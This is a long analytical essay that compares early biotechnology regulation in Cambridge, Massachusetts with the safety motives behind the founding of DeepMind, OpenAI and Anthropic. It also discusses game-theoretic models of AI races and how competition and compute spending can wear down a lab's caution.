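Cambridge made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. The dispute began with Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory, one level below the most secure kind. In February 1976 the university advertised a public meeting about the laboratory in a local newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June the *Boston Phoenix* put the story on its cover under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard."

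A secretary showed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been quarreling with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He called hearings. Until then the discussion had mostly treated recombinant DNA as a danger to laboratory workers or to the whole world. Vellucci was concerned about people living nearby, and asked why such work should go on in one of the most densely populated cities in the country and what would happen if something went down the sewers. Scheffler thinks this focus on residents was his lasting contribution, because a Massachusetts city could use its public health powers to forbid anything that might make them ill.

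The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a citizens' board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The council made this law the following month. The ordinance banned P4 work and created a city committee to oversee the biosafety committees at Harvard and MIT. David Baltimore of MIT complained to his university that experiments he wanted to do were legal under the NIH rules but forbidden in Cambridge.

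Biogen looked for an American laboratory site in 1980. It had put its headquarters in Switzerland and spread its research over several countries, partly so that no single city or government could stop it. One investor warned that the local biohazard committee would limit the company's work in Cambridge and suggested nearby towns. Biogen told the city that Cambridge was only a preference, but internally its American scientists were saying that the laboratory had to be close to MIT or Harvard. A Biogen executive in Geneva concluded that Cambridge was the better choice because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while the outcome in neighboring towns was still uncertain.

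Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. Biogen's inquiry revealed the mistake, and according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), company officials reminded the city to reinstate the rules. Biogen could have kept quiet if it had wanted only to escape regulation.

At tense hearings in the fall of 1980, a former member of the citizens' board said that she and her neighbors were very frightened. Officials discovered that some sewers near the proposed site were wooden, more than a century old, and known to leak into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste before it left the building, which was much cheaper than hauling it away. It also accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees. It refused only a yearly review of its permit, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the building and the review would have let the city shut it down at any time.

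The council passed a revised ordinance eight to one in April 1981, with Vellucci opposed. It gave the city an annual inspection instead of an annual decision about whether Biogen could stay, made companies pay the costs of compliance, and created a separate process for large-scale work. Biogen's president said the ordinance held "no surprises."

In the spring of 1982 Biogen applied to build a pilot plant that would grow bacteria at 100 times the volume the city normally allowed. Nobody came to the hearing to object. Then, on June 4, a technician poured five gallons of genetically altered *E. coli* down a laboratory sink. The company assured the public that the bacteria were not dangerous, and its president took water samples from nearby sewers and answered questions from city officials. Biogen recovered, and Vellucci attended the plant's ribbon-cutting in 1983, where he joked that the firm's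 treasurer was on his way to the city offices with the tax payments. Biogen answered for this accident once it was under scrutiny, but it is less clear whether it would have reported one that nobody else knew about.

Biogen's record on inspection and binding law in Cambridge is better than the federal scheme required. Officials could enter its laboratory every year and had legal powers there. The company had helped to write the terms, which makes its acceptance less impressive, but they were stricter than those it could have found elsewhere.

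### Certainty and credit

Scheffler argues that local rules like these helped the industry grow because they gave companies and lenders the certainty to build. Venture capitalists wanted to pay for scientists, so companies had to borrow to build laboratories, which could cost four times as much as offices and were hard to convert to other uses. Banks could not easily value research that had not yet produced anything, and they feared that angry residents might stop a half-finished project. A city permit reduced that fear, and lenders and landlords used to ask the Cambridge committee for proof that a firm had one. Biogen borrowed $4.5 million for construction with help from a city finance agency.

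Genetics Institute, the company Harvard had decided not to invest in, ran into trouble where there were no such rules. In late 1980 it planned a laboratory in Somerville, which had no ordinance, and told the city that radicals and publicity-seeking politicians had stirred up the earlier safety fears. Mark Ptashne, one of its founders, said he was willing to swallow anything the company made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the city refused a permit and began to consider a complete ban, and the company withdrew. It then tried Boston, where hundreds more residents turned out and the city passed an ordinance like the one in Cambridge. The company opened a laboratory in Boston but moved to Cambridge in 1982 because it needed room to manufacture. Its chief executive recalled that Vellucci privately promised to "roast" him at the public hearing but also said he wanted the company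 to come.

The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group founded in 1984, later encouraged towns to adopt similar rules, and in 2009 it began rating their readiness for biotechnology. The surest way to earn its top rating was to pass an ordinance modeled on Cambridge's. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had such regulations. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026) credits the Cambridge rules with helping make the city a global center of biotechnology.

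California firms, however, mostly looked for places with fewer rules, and their industry also grew quickly. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the company chose industrial South San Francisco because it expected demands for regulation elsewhere, with protesters in Berkeley chanting "we shall not be cloned." Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville for a similar reason. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. In 1982 a Genentech attorney told *The New York Times* that "Draconian regulatory measures" did not serve the industry's purpose.

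The evidence about lenders also comes mostly from the later 1980s and the 1990s, after the Cambridge rules had become familiar and easy to meet. In 1980, Biogen's strongest reason for choosing Cambridge was that its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Biogen might have gone to Emeryville if the universities had been there. In 1990, two-thirds of the companies in a Massachusetts survey still worried that local regulation would hinder them.

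Scheffler's account shows convincingly that companies may prefer a known rule to an unsettled one, even when the known rule is stricter. Biogen would accept annual inspections as long as it knew it could keep its building. This was a real form of openness to governance from a firm with no safety mission. But a company that wants certainty will also resist changes to a rule after it has built its factory, including changes that new evidence of danger might justify. Biogen's objection to annual permits was an early sign of this.

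### Why the rules loosened

By the end of 1980, scientists could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest levels of containment, and about 97 percent needed no federal registration or review. NIH had also abolished a document in which universities certified that their riskier experiments followed the rules. With that change, centralized federal monitoring of laboratory experiments nearly disappeared.

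Historians disagree about how much science contributed to the relaxation of the rules. Yi points to growing commercial and political support for deregulation, and Scheffler connects the relaxation with the Reagan administration's pro-business policies. But the major revisions came in 1978 and 1980, before Reagan took office in January 1981. The scientific case had also become stronger, because researchers had discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain long interruptions. This suggested that bacteria could not read most of these genes without help, so an accidental transfer of a harmful human or animal gene was less likely to matter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* (1981) reported that the Office of Technology Assessment had found the early fears of dangerous escaped microbes largely unfounded, although work on disease-causing organisms still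 needed strict controls.

Several of the scientists who had first raised the alarm wanted to relax the rules further than NIH did. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was worried that NIH was loosening the rules too slowly. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organizers of Asilomar proposed abolishing the advisory committee and making the remaining rules voluntary for everyone. NIH kept the committee and relaxed the rules instead. These scientists had an interest in looser rules because they had their own research to do. But they had been willing to delay that research in 1974, when they thought the danger might be real, so their change of mind is more persuasive than a company's would have been. Other industrialized countries relaxed their rules at about the same pace, which fits the view that the evidence had changed, though every country also had an industry it did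 not want to hold back.

The rules did delay some work while they lasted. The Office of Technology Assessment found that two European groups gained about a year's head start on American competitors because NIH's rules had prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. Some drug companies lost time building better containment facilities. Walters estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the advisory committee together delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most.

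Genentech and Biogen worked under the strictest safety rules only briefly. NIH began to relax its rules on copying the genes of higher organisms within months of Genentech's insulin announcement. After that, following the guidelines mostly meant paperwork, safety equipment and some waiting. Neither firm seems to have had to choose between breaking a safety rule and giving up a drug it knew how to make.

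## What DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic said about risk when they were founded

Unlike Boyer and Gilbert, Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, saw the danger of AI as a reason for careful people to build it first. He was arguing this two years before the company existed.

### DeepMind

Legg made the argument in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky, who had founded the institute now called MIRI, described giving up his early plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at most intellectual work, once he saw that they could have killed everyone. He had come to believe that nobody should build an AGI before knowing how to make it safe.

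Legg, who had just finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, thought this strategy was itself risky. He expected the safety problem to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would probably lose to someone who didn't. He also doubted that researchers could work out how to make a machine safe without a concrete design to study. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was nuts. If one of them was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose builders had never considered safety. Legg summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI."

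In another blog post, written before DeepMind was founded, Legg sketched an organization that could do this. It would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising AGI teams and dropping those that made no progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background, and once a team was making real progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible. Most of the safety work would therefore come late, when the pressure to finish would be strongest.

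Legg also gave a public warning in a talk to about 50 people in London on October 31, 2009, which Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. On his last slide, Legg predicted that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, some with the largest supercomputers of the day, but there would still be no practical theory of how to make it safe. In a written interview in 2011, after DeepMind had started, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he said maybe 5 percent, maybe 50 percent, and that nobody had a good estimate.

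Legg's concern is well documented, but he was speaking for himself, mostly to people who already took the subject seriously. The company told the general public much less. Collins (2014), in *Google buys AI start-up for US$600+ million*, quotes DeepMind's sparse website at the time of the purchase, which described the company as building "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms", with first commercial uses in simulations, e-commerce and games. The description did not indicate that one of the founders thought the product might end the human race.

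Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had made a fortune from Skype, was one of the backers who did know. He became worried about AI after a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) quotes his reason for investing in AI companies: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." There is earlier evidence of his motive in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, where he told the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky that he put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits." He knew of between two and five safety-conscious research groups and wanted many more, commercial or not.

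But Tallinn had little power over DeepMind. He has said that his fund missed the first investment round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, though the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says he was also a director. Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund invested at the start, had given money to Yudkowsky's institute too, but he seems to have treated DeepMind more as an investment. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, Thiel liked the company in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream.

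Demis Hassabis, who led the company, is harder to classify. The same review describes him as above all a scientist who wanted to understand reality. He also believed that powerful AI would be safest if a single team of the best researchers developed it in seclusion, a plan that people around him compared to the Manhattan Project. That account comes from a biography published sixteen years after the founding, so it is weaker evidence than Legg's comments. "Safety-motivated" fairly describes Legg and Tallinn's investment, but it is too strong for the company as a whole, because DeepMind's stated purpose was to build general intelligence and its founders discussed the danger mainly with people who were already worried.

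### OpenAI

Elon Musk had also invested in DeepMind, and he tried to buy it in early 2014 but lost to Google. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, sent Musk the earliest known document of what became OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had been considering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like pay if it worked. He added that the group would "aggressively support all regulation."

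The email gives no reason for ruling out Google. Musk gave one the following February, when he told Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." He and Altman worried both that nobody would be able to control a very powerful machine and that a single company would control it. A second lab is a sensible response to the danger of monopoly, but it does little to prevent an uncontrollable machine and may make one more likely if the two labs race each other.

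Altman's next proposal, on June 24, addressed both. OpenAI would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, because a future in which many people held the power seemed safest to him. Safety would be "a first-class requirement." Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right use was unclear. Altman was also preparing a letter calling for AI regulation, but he wanted to release it only after the lab was under way, when he thought more people would sign. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The delay may have been good tactics, but it meant that the lab would exist before anyone discussed what labs should be allowed to do.

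The founders then discussed a way to stop themselves from releasing something dangerous. In an October 2015 email, Altman suggested that he and Musk become the first members of a "Safety Board" that would hold a "second key" for releases, according to a list on the website techyes of exhibits from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By November 20 the idea had become a proposed bylaw, which appears in emails that OpenAI later published. The board would have to consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Musk's reply was about the corporate structure. He thought the nonprofit should be independent of Y Combinator, and that it would probably be better to have an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it.

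Three weeks later, on December 11, the founders publicly described a much more idealistic purpose. OpenAI (2015) announced a nonprofit that would advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI might do, and equally hard to imagine the damage if people built or used it incorrectly. They wanted a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The announcement did not mention Google, the proposed safety board or Altman's offer to support all regulation.

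The copy of OpenAI's founding announcement now on its website omits the word "safely," which was the original sentence's only condition on spreading the technology. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement on the day it came out, including a hope that AI would be as widely and evenly distributed "as is possible safely." MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The website copy has only "as possible."

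In private, the founders took that condition seriously almost from the start. On January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote in response to an essay arguing that open publication would help careless AI developers. He said it would make sense to become "less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits. He added that publishing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes." Musk answered, "Yup." In March, Brockman proposed telling a magazine's fact-checker that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

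### Recruits, money and control

Recruitment also influenced the announcement. Three days before it appeared, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Brockman had already written that the message should appeal above all to researchers, or at least those the founders wanted to hire.

A moral purpose was valuable to OpenAI, which could not match its rivals' salaries. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI's first offers were $175,000 and a small share in Y Combinator's startups. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers. OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000, and Altman reported staff joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

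OpenAI's founders may still have meant what they wrote in their founding statement. Some researchers turned down more money, which is decent evidence that they believed it. Altman had also tried to reduce one obvious conflict of interest. He hoped that paying people partly in Y Combinator shares would give them a chance of wealth that did not depend on what they built. But the founders were competing for staff when they wrote the statement, and they knew it would help them recruit.

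Fortune (2024) reports that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk told Brockman that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so they should announce a $1 billion commitment, and he would cover whatever others did not. The announcement said that the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years, but readers had little reason to expect that so little of it would arrive. The nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

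Later documents from Musk's lawsuit show that in 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit company, and that Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Brockman objected that OpenAI was supposed to prevent anyone from becoming a dictator by controlling AGI, and that Musk's terms could make him one. ABC News covered this concern about dictatorship in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. In his private diary from the same period, Brockman wondered whether this was the founders' chance to get free of Musk, and what would get him to $1 billion.

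Both sides chose their evidence to win a case. OpenAI published the emails that showed Musk seeking control and profit, and Musk's lawyers emphasized the diary. This evidence also dates from two years after the founding, when the founders had begun to see how much computing power they would need, so it is poor evidence that anyone started OpenAI to get rich. It does suggest that the founders feared concentrated power in one another's hands as well as in Google's.

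Calling OpenAI "safety-motivated" is about half right. The founders' early emails contain real safety proposals, which are more convincing than the announcement because they weren't written for publication. But the founders wrote at least as much about beating Google, and they tended to assume that this would make the world safer.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, joined Karnofsky's 2011 call with Tallinn and was more skeptical than Tallinn about the danger. Tallinn compared AI safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei understood the case for caution, but he thought ideas such as "friendly AI" were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. He said that perhaps there was no bomb, or perhaps the actions people took to defuse it were "the ones most likely to set off the bomb," which is much the same objection that critics later made to Anthropic.

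By 2016 he was working on the problem himself, as a lead author of a widely read paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. He then joined OpenAI, where he led much of the work on large language models. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that he was leaving with several colleagues. It described the parting as friendly, did not mention a dispute over safety, and said the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

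The people involved have since described the split in different ways. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Amodei and the others left in part because they did not think OpenAI was focused enough on safety. Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that his group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that making them bigger would not be enough without work on safety. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason for the split. He put more weight on trust, and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could carry out your own.

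These accounts of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI are compatible, but they support different judgments. If the founders left because OpenAI neglected safety, they made a sacrifice for it, but if they left because they distrusted the leadership, they may mostly have wanted to be in charge. They probably had both reasons. The only account from the time is OpenAI's, and OpenAI had strong reasons to describe the departure politely.

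Anthropic's first public statements about risk were mild. When it announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, it called itself a safety and research company and said that its research would lead to more capable, general and reliable AI systems. It said that large models could be unpredictable, unreliable and opaque, which are concerns an ordinary software customer might also have raised. Anthropic first made the case about catastrophe at length in a 2023 essay on its views about AI safety, by which time it was also selling its chatbot, Claude.

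Anthropic's first lead investor, Tallinn, knew he was funding a company founded for safety. He contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, and led the 2021 round. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, rather than taking one himself, because he wanted a director who shared his worries. The safety purpose therefore helped Anthropic raise its first money, just as OpenAI's had helped it hire. Anthropic also had a reason to keep that purpose that an ordinary startup lacks, because an investor like Tallinn would be quick to notice if the company abandoned it.

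Of the three labs, Anthropic best fits the label "safety-motivated". Several of its founders had worked on AI safety before they had a company to promote, and their first big backer invested because he was afraid of AI. The founders also believed larger models would work and wanted to build them, so safety was not the only motive even at Anthropic.

### The careful-builder argument

The founders of the three labs used much the same reasoning, though few of them set it out in full at the time:

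1. Someone will build very powerful AI, whatever we do.
2. It could be catastrophic.
3. The danger depends partly on how careful the leading builders are.
4. We would be more careful than the people who would otherwise lead.
5. Therefore we should build it.

Legg made nearly all of this argument in comments in 2008. Altman began his first email with the first premise and took the fourth for granted. Anthropic has since openly stated the conclusion that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier.

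For the argument to hold, a new lab must be more careful than its rivals and must also add no more danger than its care removes. Nobody knows the true numbers, but suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless lab leads and 10 percent if a careful one does, and that founding a careful lab gives it a one-in-three chance of taking the lead from a careless one. Founding it then cuts the overall risk by about 3 percentage points. But if the extra competition makes every lab hurry and that adds 5 points, the founders have made things worse even though they are more careful. A careful lab might also reduce the risk by improving its rivals' habits.

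Some evidence suggests that the founding of new labs sped up AI development. OpenAI's founding ended Hassabis's hope of a single team, and he felt betrayed by how it happened. According to the *Book review*, Musk and Reid Hoffman, later an OpenAI donor, had heard DeepMind's plans at a DeepMind safety meeting at SpaceX and then used what they learned to help start a rival. In the clearest case, in Mallaby's account, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Once ChatGPT became popular, the labs had much less reason to release their models slowly.

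Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. The company wrote in its 2023 essay that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI. Anthropic did hold back, and this probably hurt its business, since OpenAI won the early market. But if Mallaby is right, Anthropic sped up the race anyway, because OpenAI reacted to what it thought Anthropic might do. OpenAI might well have released a chatbot within months without the rumor, so the rumor may have affected the timing of the release more than the outcome.

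The founders' main reply to the objection is the first premise, that Google or someone else was going to build AGI regardless. If that is true, another lab changes the timing a little, while a more careful leader could change the result a great deal. Anthropic adds that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers, much as Legg had said that safety work needs a concrete design. This second reply is stronger because it would justify a lab that stayed just behind the leaders, though it is a weaker defense of a lab that takes the lead.

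Each lab made the first premise more plausible for the next. By 2015 Altman could point to Google, which owned DeepMind, and by 2021 the most obvious rival to a new safety lab was OpenAI. Each time, founders worried about AI judged that an earlier lab, whose founders had shared that worry, was not careful enough. They may have been right, but they were judging their own carefulness, and the conclusion let them do work they already wanted to do.

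Yudkowsky had answered Legg differently in 2008, saying that nobody was "being graded on a curve." If a safe machine requires a certain level of understanding, a builder who falls short still fails, even if every rival is worse. Another commenter accepted that racing a more reckless rival could sometimes be right, but warned that people apply this reasoning in a biased way. Legg replied that a perfectly safe design on paper would be no use if someone else's machine had already killed everyone. Their disagreement depends on whether each precaution lowers the risk a little, which would make a somewhat more careful lab worth having, or whether only a nearly complete solution will work, in which case such a lab gains very little.

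Tallinn, who invested in two of the three labs, had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he called its creation "proliferation." By April 2023 he believed that his plan to steer AI by investing in it had failed, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a new model. He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he was not sure anyone should be working on such powerful models.

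## How competition and the need for money can wear down a safety purpose

The careful-builder argument depends on a careful lab staying careful once it has rivals. But a lab can take fewer precautions even if nobody in it stops worrying about safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why with a short mathematical model. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper two years before OpenAI was founded.

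### The race model

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works safely is the winner's s, regardless of the other teams' precautions. If the AI is not safe, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

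A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows only its own capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, each team's safety level is

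s = x / (ne − e + 1)

Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount d. If it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. It would have won anyway if all n − 1 rivals had lower capability, which has probability xⁿ⁻¹, so the expected loss from the cut is d × xⁿ⁻¹.

By cutting safety, a team gains a chance of overtaking a rival that was just ahead. That rival has almost the same capability, and so almost the same safety level. Overtaking it replaces an outcome worth (1 − e)s with one worth s, a gain of es. The chance of overtaking depends on how close together the scores are. If safety is a fixed fraction k of capability, each score is (1 − k)x, and cutting safety by d helps a team as much as d/(1 − k) of extra capability would. The team's probability of winning rises by (n − 1)xⁿ⁻² × d/(1 − k).

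The team stops cutting when the loss equals the gain. Substituting s = kx cancels the powers of x and leaves 1 − k = ek(n − 1), so k = 1/(ne − e + 1).

The most capable team wins, and the best of n random draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). Multiplying this by k gives the winner's expected safety, which is also the overall chance of avoiding disaster:

| Number of teams | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 | e = 0.05 |
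|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With two teams at full enmity, the chance of a safe outcome is one in three, and with five it is one in six. Reducing enmity to 0.25 raises the chance for five teams to about 0.42, higher than for two teams at full enmity. When enmity is very low, adding teams makes a safe outcome slightly more likely, because the winner is then likely to be highly capable and strong teams take fewer risks. Even then, the chance of a safe outcome with five teams rises only to five in six as enmity approaches zero, because the teams' scores are so close that one team can overtake several rivals with a tiny cut in safety.

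Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capability makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If two teams at full enmity don't know even their own capability, their expected safety is one half instead of one third.

### Where founding purpose fits

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss why anyone starts a team, so applying their model to founders requires interpretation. A founder who mainly wants the outcome to be safe, whoever wins, has a low e. An investor whose only stake is in one lab has a high e, because a rival's safe win could make the shares worthless. OpenAI's founders wanted AI to benefit everyone, which lowers e, but they also feared that a single company would control it, which raises e by making even a safe win by Google hard to accept.

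Distrust of rivals can have the same effect as enmity toward them. Suppose a founder who feels no enmity (e = 0) believes her own AI would be safe with probability 0.6 and a rival's with probability 0.4. Winning is then worth 0.2 to her, the same as it would be to a founder with e = 1/3 who thought either lab's AI would be safe with probability 0.6. People who sincerely believe they are more careful than their rivals therefore have a motive to cut corners to win, and the motive is stronger the less they trust their rivals.

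A new lab also adds a team, and in the model, going from two teams to three at full enmity lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 0.33 to 0.25. To make up for this, the newcomer would have to bring everyone's enmity below about 0.63. The model gives all teams the same level of enmity, so it cannot properly represent one caring lab among several indifferent ones. But judging by what a lab gains and loses by cutting precautions, the caring lab would probably take more precautions and win less often if its rivals' behavior stayed the same.

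### What the model leaves out

In the model, the teams race once and the first to finish takes everything. According to an article in Lawfare, however, real AI competition has no finish line, rivals quickly copy new knowledge, and AI products have few of the network effects that would keep an early leader ahead. If so, a lab that waits three months loses some sales but can catch up, and the reward for haste is smaller than in the model.

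The model also has no regulator and no customers who would pay more for a safer product. In *AI arms race*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader proposed adding a government and another suggested that a system might need to be safe in some respects to work at all. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds regulation, as well as competition among the businesses that buy AI models. In an earlier, simpler model, weak safety regulation could backfire, but this effect disappeared in the 2026 model.

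The result changes more when the race continues over time. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly, so the result depends on how far away the goal is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when capability has run ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits for good. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, they stop racing without government intervention, purely to protect their profits. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about society's losses would find it easier to hold back, so a sincere safety purpose could turn a market that would always race into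 one where restraint is possible.

But restraint also requires trust. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. In its model, when the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if its rival stops. But if each thinks the other is too likely to be a reckless firm that never stops, both continue until disaster. This is awkward for the safety-minded labs, because OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind and some of Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI.

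These models also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information on rivals' progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that can hide its progress has more reason to break a mutual slowdown, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Knowing rivals' progress is therefore useful when labs can respond to each other's restraint, though it is dangerous when they can only race.

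More competition usually weakens safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Each firm in the model puts a larger share into speed as others enter, and above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects the AI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also lead some firms to delay deploying AI so that they can learn from a rival's mistakes.

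A lab could try to slow its rivals by committing to slow down first. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues think this can work if the commitment is credible. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. In his scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that labs put into capability research would extend this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption borrowed from another group's scenario, so the difference between the two outcomes matters more than the exact numbers. When only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

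Gan also separates two reasons why labs go too fast. They are competing for a prize, and each bears only part of the harm it risks. The prize accounts for about 65 percent of the extra danger in his main case and 44 percent when the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, averaged over the two ways of doing the calculation. A founder who cares about everyone's losses no longer has the second reason to go too fast, but still has to compete for the prize.

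*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from human behavior. Pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and more immediate reward but built up a risk. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all drove unsafe choices, so an appetite for risk alone could not explain them. Volunteers in a game have far less at stake than a lab does, and they have no safety staff to argue with them. Real labs face the same kind of choice whenever they consider postponing a release for more tests, because the delay could lose them market share, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

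### The cost of staying in the race

AI labs also need far more money to compete than early biotechnology firms did. Genentech and Biogen each started with less than $1 million, and Genentech's 1980 share offering raised a little over $38 million, or roughly $150 million in today's money.

According to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and another $11 billion in November, and has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November for about $93.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company, and sold another $26.0 billion of stock privately to suppliers (Anthropic, 2026). By then it had promised to spend $900.9 billion by 2045, mostly on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports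 that $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about $194 million a day, which is more than Genentech's entire share offering raised in today's money.

Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on keeping up with rivals. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, and only $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Many customers can leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. The company told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate enough cash for these commitments.

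Fixed spending commitments make caution more expensive. A lab that rents computing power by the month can cut its spending when it holds back a model, but one with a long contract has to keep paying while customers try a competitor's product. Amodei has described a dilemma in which a lab loses customers if it buys too little capacity and can't pay its bills if it buys too much. He said Anthropic plans for a scenario pessimistic enough that it has only about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse.

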